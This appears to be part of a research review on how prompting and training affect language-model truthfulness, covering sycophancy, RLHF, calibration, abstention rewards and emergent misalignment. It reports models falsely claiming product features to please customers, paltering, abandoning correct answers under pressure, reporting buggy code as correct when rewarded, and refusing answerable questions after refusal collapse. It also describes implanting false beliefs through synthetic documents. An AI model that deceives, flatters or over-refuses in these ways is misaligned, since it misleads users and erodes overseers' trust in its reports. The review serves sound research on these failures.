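In other cases, the truth of an answer depends on how a document defines a term. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract that requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which it defines as the names listed in an exhibit. The distributor therefore doesn't have to report misuse of a similar name that isn't listed. A model that sees only the reporting clause may answer that the distributor must report it, which would be reasonable if "Trademarks" had its usual meaning.

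The researchers tested whether models follow a definition they are given, using 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. When the definition was removed, both returned to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so their answers depended very closely on the definition. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0%.

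The more serious problem was that models did not seem to detect missing definitions. On questions about an invented trading desk and restaurant group, GPT-6 Astra was wrong 36.5% of the time about common words with a new meaning, 12.7% about invented words and 4.2% about words used normally. Unlike a familiar word, an unfamiliar one may show that a definition is missing. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that DeepSeek V4 Flash had got wrong, all ten repeated the same wrong answer for 41% of the questions.

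In real contracts, supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 of 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the test, because models wrote most of the questions and answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, chosen mainly because two checking models had disagreed with the answer key, and found that 14 were invalid or poorly supported by the source.

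An instruction to rely on a text can also make a false statement the right answer. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues placed false statements, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, among true ones and asked base models about them. They counted repeating a planted statement as an error. But the worked examples at the start of each prompt included an instruction to answer only from the text, so "Sydney" was the faithful answer.

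The study compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, which has a different design that compresses the preceding text into a running summary. With longer texts, there were 279 cases in which the largest model of each type could state the fact correctly without the text. Pythia repeated the planted falsehood in 264 of these cases and Mamba in 210. Mamba's answers were true more often but followed the task less well. The difference may not reflect greater sensitivity to truth, because models of Mamba's type are generally worse at retrieving information from a prompt.

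### Truth or the norm of the task

In the experiments, models often apply the standard the task requires, but a different standard can interfere when the prompt does not rule it out. The models do not track only the general truth of statements, because then they would not repeat the planted capital or an unusual definition. But they do not simply follow the task's standard either, since facts about Australia can affect their answers about a user's beliefs.

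The tests of beliefs and definitions cannot show which norm a passing model follows, because both norms recommend the same answer. It is true that the user has the belief and that the contract does not require the report. The norms recommend different answers only when a task calls for a false statement, as in the "opposite day" test. In that test, the task largely determined Gemma 3's answers to general factual questions.

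### What instructions to be accurate achieve

Yee and colleagues told models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" in their reasoning. Depending on the problem set, this raised recovery by 1 to 8 percentage points for GPT-4 and 3 to 13 points for Claude. For Llama, the change ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. The instruction also raised Claude's visible recoveries from 2–4% of cases to 12–17%.

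Randomly replacing ten characters of the earlier text had a larger effect on Claude, which then recovered in at least 98.5% of cases, almost always without mentioning an error. Yee and colleagues expected the damaged text to make further errors seem more likely. The damage may also have led the model to rely less on the reasoning and more on the original question.

When the task was to confirm a belief, an instruction to check facts made answers worse. The table gives the accuracy that Nguyen and Salim measured on false claims, averaged over their ten models.

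| Wording of the belief | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The large gains in the last column show that the models could often do the task once the prompt ruled out the other reading. The same instruction could also stop a model from correcting a user who needs to know that a belief is false.

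Instructions help little when the model lacks the information it needs. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash explain a term in its own words and then answer with that explanation in the prompt. Accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. With the definition from the source, accuracy reached 96.6%.

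## How training on human approval changes truthfulness

A model can have the information it needs and still state something false because training rewarded the false statement more than the true one. RLHF rewards the answers that raters prefer, and raters do not always prefer true answers. A rater who shares a user's misconception may mark a correction as an error. Another may know the facts but prefer the answer that is kinder to the user. A rater who cannot check a claim can judge only how good it sounds. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters also mark down admissions of ignorance, which teaches models to answer confidently whether or not they have grounds to.

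### How training amplifies a bias in the ratings

Suppose a customer writes "I assume this television has 8K resolution", but it doesn't. In this example, with invented numbers, a model before RLHF agrees with the customer in 10% of its answers and corrects them in the rest. Raters can look up the resolution in 25% of cases, and they always prefer the correction when they do. In the other 75% they can't look it up, and they prefer a confident "Yes, it does" 80% of the time. Overall, they prefer the false answer in 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of comparisons.

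A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the false answer a score that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the true one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next with a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.5. The model gives that answer 14% of the time when β is 1, 46% when it is 5 and 87% when it is 10. The formula has no term for the model's internal estimate, which could remain at 0.02 throughout.

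If the raters could check half the claims instead of a quarter, they would prefer the false answer in only 40% of comparisons. Training with a β of 10 would then reduce the false answer's frequency from 10% to 0.2%. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on whether the raters tend to prefer true or false answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's error than to answers that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 answers of each kind per question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

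### The shopping experiment

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues measured the effect of approval training on truth-sensitivity, using the simulated shop described earlier. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the assistant's hidden table listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. In the last two versions, the assistant could please the customer most by falsely claiming that the cheapest product had the feature.

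The table shows how often two Llama models claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF.

| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

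Before training, Llama-3-8B was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when it was present than when it was absent. After training, the difference was 30 points. Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the claims are distributed the same way in every condition and 1 if the condition completely determines the claim. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They describe the trained model as largely indifferent to the facts, but its claims still depended on them to some extent.

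An accuracy score could have hidden this change. If the table had listed 90% of products as having the feature a customer wanted and the other 10% as lacking it, the same model's claims would have matched the table 85% of the time before RLHF and 91% afterwards. The score would have risen because the model answered "yes" more often, even though its answers depended less on the facts.

False claims increased more when the model lacked information. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was unspecified and about 16-fold when it was absent. But missing information cannot explain the false claims about absent features, because the prompt contained the right answer. Liang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each product had the feature, and concluded that training had mainly changed the models' claims to customers, not their internal estimates. The Bullshit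 Index, which is higher when claims follow estimates less closely, rose by 0.285.

Some of the misleading replies contained no false claim. Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, rose by 57.8% in the shop, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. In one example, the customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the model named the two products that had one. After RLHF, it recommended a cheaper product whose filter type was unspecified, said the product "may meet your requirement" and praised its other features.

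Paltering also became more harmful after RLHF. Liang and colleagues scored purchases from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing. Other things being equal, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower afterwards. The association for unverified claims barely changed.

### Reasoning and conflicts of interest

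Liang and colleagues also tested how prompts affect existing chat models, using 2,400 scenarios in which assistants recommend products or give advice. When told to reason step by step before answering, the models produced more paltering and empty rhetoric, meaning fluent language without substance. For GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

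A conflict of interest had a more consistent effect. When the prompt told models to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, all the forms of misleading language became more common. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This part of the study involved no new training, so a prompt alone can have effects similar to those of approval training.

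### How far the results extend

The models in the shop experiment were small, and their training rewarded only a customer's satisfaction at the end of a conversation, whereas commercial developers combine many objectives. The models already replied like chat models before this training, so the experiment shows the effect of additional approval training, not the whole difference between a base model and a chat model.

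The two models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-70B also stood in for people by playing the customer and rating the answers used for training. The experiment therefore shows what optimising for a simulated customer's approval can do. How similar the result would be with human raters depends on how closely their preferences resemble the simulated ones.

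An AI judge also classified the replies, which is a minor problem for claims about a listed feature but a larger one for categories such as paltering. In a check with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each reply for each category, and their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. In a further study, people accepted 89% to 96% of its verdicts, but they had seen its reasoning first, which probably influenced them. The figures for false claims are therefore stronger evidence than those for misleading language.

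### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user, even when this makes the answer less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. It also describes an analysis of Anthropic's human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Many researchers have therefore blamed approval training for sycophancy, but recent comparisons of models at successive stages of training complicate this explanation.

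Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or gave socially flattering advice, for example by accepting the user's framing of a dispute. The table gives averages for the three models. Preference training here means training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two of the models also went through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards before release.

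| Form of sycophancy | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Socially flattering advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increases came from instruction tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' results, since a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others may have little net effect. Approval training may also have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the example answers came from models that had already been through preference training.

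Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the origin depends on the type of sycophancy. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They separated two quantities that a simple count of changed answers combines:

gap = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

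push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the user's suggested answer 0.25, while a chat model gives them 0.90 and 0.05. The gaps in log probability are 0.69 and 2.89. A suggestion that reduces both gaps by 1 changes the base model's answer but not the chat model's. Post-training made the gaps about 2 to 20 times larger, so a chat model can change its answer less often even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

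Every base model was already influenced by claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Part of this influence came from simply mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Post-training changed the size of these effects but mostly preserved their ranking.

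After the model had answered correctly, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no reason or alternative. The base models mostly kept their answers, but the released chat models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, chat models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question. A bare objection is weak evidence, so abandoning firmly held answers at these rates looks more like compliance than learning from the user.

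Even here, approval training was not always the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only instruction tuning gave in to pressure most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every training stage. Yang and colleagues' base models also abandoned many correct answers under pressure, which appears to contradict Yao and colleagues. But the users in Yang and colleagues' test offered arguments and citations as well as simple objections, and the models wrote free-form answers, so the two tests did not measure quite the same thing.

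### Confidence before and after training

If training distorts a model's estimates and its claims in the same direction, the Bullshit Index cannot detect the distortion, but a calibration test can, because it compares the estimates with the facts. The usual measure is calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Calibration error was higher in the chat version of every pair, rising from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B, for example. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while each chat version gave between 560 and 2,061.

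That is an increase of 10 to 35 times, partly because the chat models gave many more confident answers of all kinds. The share of confident answers that were correct fell from 96–97% to 74–90%, which is still a serious loss for anyone who relies on high confidence instead of checking an answer. Asking again would not reveal most of the errors, because the chat models consistently repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of these cases.

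Part of the increase came from the chat format. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in three chat models as in their base versions, but 4 to 14 times as common when both versions received the same plain prompts. They measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which also rises if a model settles on a standard wording. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from how the models phrase answers, not how likely they rate the answers to be true.

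The comparison covers all training after pre-training, so it does not isolate the effect of approval. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models also became more overconfident on mathematics after training on verified answers. Not all fine-tuning damages calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes three ways of training Qwen3-4B further on the same tasks. Imitating selected correct answers left the model well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.034, while a method based on preferred and rejected answers made its confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the effect may differ in size there.

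Even good calibration doesn't guarantee that users know how uncertain a model is. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it phrases every reply as "The answer is X", users cannot tell that 30% of the replies are wrong.

### Rating answers after their consequences are known

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for false claims by delaying the rating. The simulated customer talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and learned whether the purchase had the required feature before rating the conversation. A customer who was pleased by a false "yes" and bought the product would therefore know the claim was false when giving the rating.

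Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings brought its average satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average purchase score fell to −0.71. Training on delayed ratings gave a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a higher purchase score, 0.18, so customers were better off on average with the assistant they rated lower.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the assistant once before and once after learning the outcome.

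| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first impressions of the two assistants were almost identical, so ratings collected at that point could not have shown which was better. The benefit also extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. Sycophancy fell only slightly.

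Delayed ratings help only when the consequences reveal the error. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly told them that a suitable product lacked the feature, they would not have found out, so a later rating would have been no better informed than an immediate one.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the television example, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the false answer's advantage, and it would keep the false answer at its original 10% however strongly the model was trained on the reward. But developers would need to recognise false beliefs and agreement with them during training, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief or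 an answer endorses it indirectly.

Overconfidence may need a separate correction. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could raise a preferred answer's score above a rejected one's, and made the limit stricter when the model was uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this led to up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary preference training, without lowering scores on their general reasoning tests.

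## What training on correct or false answers does

Human raters sometimes reward a false answer because they cannot check it or because it pleases them. Developers can avoid this by rewarding only answers that match a known solution. Whether a model also learns to admit ignorance depends on how they score a wrong answer compared with no answer.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering is therefore better however small p is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give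 no credit for abstaining. On such tests, a model that always guesses when unsure outscores an equally well-informed model that admits uncertainty.

Their alternative is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't fit their formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, and should answer. One that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.6 points and should abstain. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary scoring.

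Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for tests, with the threshold stated in each question's instructions. Other researchers have used similar rules as rewards in training.

### Rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave models +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. They compared this three-way reward with a two-way reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. Their training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores the abstentions higher, so training reinforces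 them. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, the group's average is above 0, so training makes abstaining less common.

They trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
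| With documents, two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Without documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Without documents, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers, but the model stopped abstaining, and without documents it also gave more wrong answers than before. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 60% both with and without documents. With documents, it produced 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers than the two-way reward, so the model was probably refusing some questions it could have answered.

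A further test by Wei and colleagues shows how closely the model's refusals followed its chance of being right, p. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering has the higher expected reward only when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Across these three rewards, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the lost answers were therefore right, as expected if the model had given up answers with a 50–75% chance of being right. The change from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, since only about 13% of the lost answers were right. Each figure comes from a separate training run, so the comparison is rough.

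The model also abstained selectively. It abstained on 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, but on only 2.7% of school mathematics problems, which were not part of its training. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. A mere habit of saying "I don't know" would not produce such a large difference in abstention, although the model might recognise hard questions partly by their wording.

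Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, extended this kind of reward to long answers. A second model compared each answer with web pages and scored it 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scored 1, but a penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged constant refusal. In Qwen3-8B, training reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On two sets of short questions, wrong answers fell by 44.4% and 21.7%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had changed when the model answered without removing the information behind its answers.

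### When penalties lead to refusing everything

A penalty for errors can also make a model refuse questions it could easily answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that the same +1, 0, −1 reward caused abstention to surge early in training and that the model did not recover.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer, even when a question is easy, because its tendency to answer is partly shared between questions. The reward for right answers and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model could both correct this, but the effect of each is multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but about 0.001 when P is 0.001,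 so both corrections are very weak once the model rarely answers.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training mixture, the median stayed at 1.000. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

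Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that retrieved documents may have made answering worthwhile on average, but this cannot be the whole reason. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B initially got more of the training questions wrong than right, yet it still answered about a third of them after training. When a model does collapse, its refusals don't show whether it has the answer.

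### Rewarding stated confidence

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They used a trained probe to read the confidence from the model's activations, so the test does not show whether the model could have stated its confidence in words.

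In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried Kalai and colleagues' rule directly, with a random threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and refused too many questions even when the threshold was 0. They then had a model write down its confidence.

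They then had the model state a number c with each answer. Its reward was the average score it would have earned across all thresholds t if it had answered only when c was at least t. To keep the scores bounded, they gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Answering at thresholds below c adds c to the average if the answer is right and subtracts c if it is wrong. Abstaining at thresholds above c adds c − c². The total reward is therefore 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

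If the model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2cp − c². This is highest when c equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20.

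In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward in a different way, by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence from an ordinary reward for correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed, and tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
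|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding a reward for calibrated confidence barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated miscalibration on the trained task. On other tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error, while rewarding correctness alone increased that error.

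Wu and colleagues tested a harder transfer by training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and testing it on obscure facts. The model answered only about 6% of the factual questions correctly, both before and after training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The results only partly support this. The model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but a calibration error of 0.46 at 6% accuracy means it was still heavily overconfident.

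### Questions that nobody can check

The gains partly carry over to new subjects, but the researchers could measure this only because they had the answers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) instead used mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Ordinary training on verified answers made models more likely to answer these problems confidently. Adding 10% of such problems to the training data reduced this tendency with little loss of accuracy, but adding 50% could harm performance on solvable problems.

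No amount of correct feedback can fully ensure that a model gives its own best estimate on questions whose answers the developers don't know. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. The engineer is right about every program used in training but would miss some subtler bugs. A model that reports its own best estimate and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict would give identical answers throughout training. They would differ only on programs that fool the engineer.

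Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method based only on behaviour cannot select for one of these models over another, so it may produce the one that predicts the verdict. If the engineer also makes errors during training that follow a learnable pattern, any model that earns the highest possible reward must reproduce them. The first result shows that the undesirable outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, and it does not cover methods that use a model's activations.

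Some rewards make the false answer the more profitable one. In Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, a model has to say whether a program works. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r only if the input does reveal a fault. If it answers "correct", it always earns b, because tests can miss bugs and so cannot confirm that a program is right. On a buggy program, the honest answer therefore pays better only when

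p × r > b

where p is the model's chance of finding a valid input. One model they used succeeded 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no model trained above this threshold ended up giving the dishonest answer almost every time. Below it, honesty collapsed unless the model got better at finding proof quickly enough.

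That improvement depended on checking. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checked reward with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the rate the model would have earned the reward at the start of training. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models with the checked reward stayed honest or became honest again, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. Too large a reward for the honest answer also caused errors. When p × r was three times b, two code models called about half of all working programs buggy.

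The collapsed models still distinguished true conclusions from false ones internally. The logic puzzles asked whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's activations that separated conclusions that followed from those that did not. In ten models whose honesty later collapsed, the same probe still scored a conclusion that followed higher than one that did not 92–99% of the time. But the scores of conclusions that did not follow had risen, so the probe now classified 55–98% of them as following at its original cutoff. Training had moved the activations in the same direction as the models' reports. These were small models, and the prompt contained everything they needed to solve the puzzles.

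*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests a way to train models without correct answers. In this method, called peer prediction, a model gets a higher reward when its answer helps predict other models' answers. The researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive, and 37,079 questions whose correct answers they withheld from training. The method recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. Whether the method would help if all the models shared a misconception is doubtful, since their answers would then predict one another well.

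### Fine-tuning on bad advice

If training can make a model more truthful on subjects it was not trained on, training on falsehoods might make it less truthful on all subjects. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In later experiments, some of these answers recommended self-harm or expressed a desire to take over the world.

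*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the effect and extends it to wrong advice in other fields. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while a subtly wrong one had more technical detail and a less conspicuous error. Training on either kind caused substantial misalignment, and the subtle errors caused slightly more, so the effect does not require crude or cartoonish writing.

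Training on wrong advice about subjects other than health can also cause misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and many more unacceptable ones afterwards. After the career advice, misalignment was generally most common on questions about safety and harm, which most resembled the training data, and less common on questions about the model's outlook or everyday relationships. The idea that training turns down a single general setting for correctness would not by itself explain this unevenness.

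*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones cut the rate of misaligned answers by about a third and improved answers to new medical questions. Deleting the same quarter, or rewording it while keeping the bad advice, had little effect, so the content of the answers mattered more than their wording. Telling the writer of the corrections to sound like a careful, harm-avoiding assistant also made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that the model simply copies a caring or careless tone.

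Even so, these experiments do not isolate falsehood, because bad medical advice is both untrue and harmful, and correcting it removes both faults. The researchers also measured mainly whether answers in other fields were harmful, not whether they were false. A model could start giving dangerous advice and still name every capital city correctly. This would fit the persona explanation well, since a careless or malicious character may give harmful advice without being wrong about everything. Joshi and colleagues came closer to testing falsehood itself when they found that training a model on popular misconceptions made it less truthful about other misconceptions. A more direct test would train a model on harmless errors, such as wrong capitals, and measure its accuracy in unrelated subjects.

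The effect is also easy to weaken. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models on each of three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. Only one of the six trained models showed clear misalignment, in 18% of its answers.

### Implanting false facts

Training a model on wrong answers can teach it a way of answering. To change what it treats as fact, researchers instead train it on documents that take a falsehood for granted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a language model writes about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each and the researchers train the target model on them as if they were more pre-training text. One set of documents stated that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they had rejected. Another gave false tips for baking cakes. The researchers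 then used multiple-choice questions and an AI judge to test whether the model's answers agreed with the falsehood.

A model that agrees with an implanted fact when asked directly may only be repeating it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests whether the model also uses the fact in related reasoning, such as estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it maintains the fact when challenged. Facts implanted through documents often passed these tests, although those that contradicted basic world knowledge were less stable. A model that draws inferences from a falsehood has learned more than a style of answering, because its internal estimate has changed and its false answers agree with that estimate.

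The weakness of the more extreme falsehoods fits Amodei's argument that truths support one another. A false law of physics conflicts with far more of a model's training text than a false result in a Kansas referendum does. Krestnikov's small models did not favour truth over a consistent error, but they had no such body of other knowledge.

Placing a false fact in the prompt has a weaker effect than training on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact with models given the fact only in their instructions. The prompted models gave up the false claim more readily when a user pushed back over several turns. The paper also tests a model trained on documents that were each preceded by the fact the document assumed, to teach the model to treat whatever its instructions stated as true. This worked better than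 prompting an ordinary model, but the model still gave up claims under pressure more readily than models trained on them directly.

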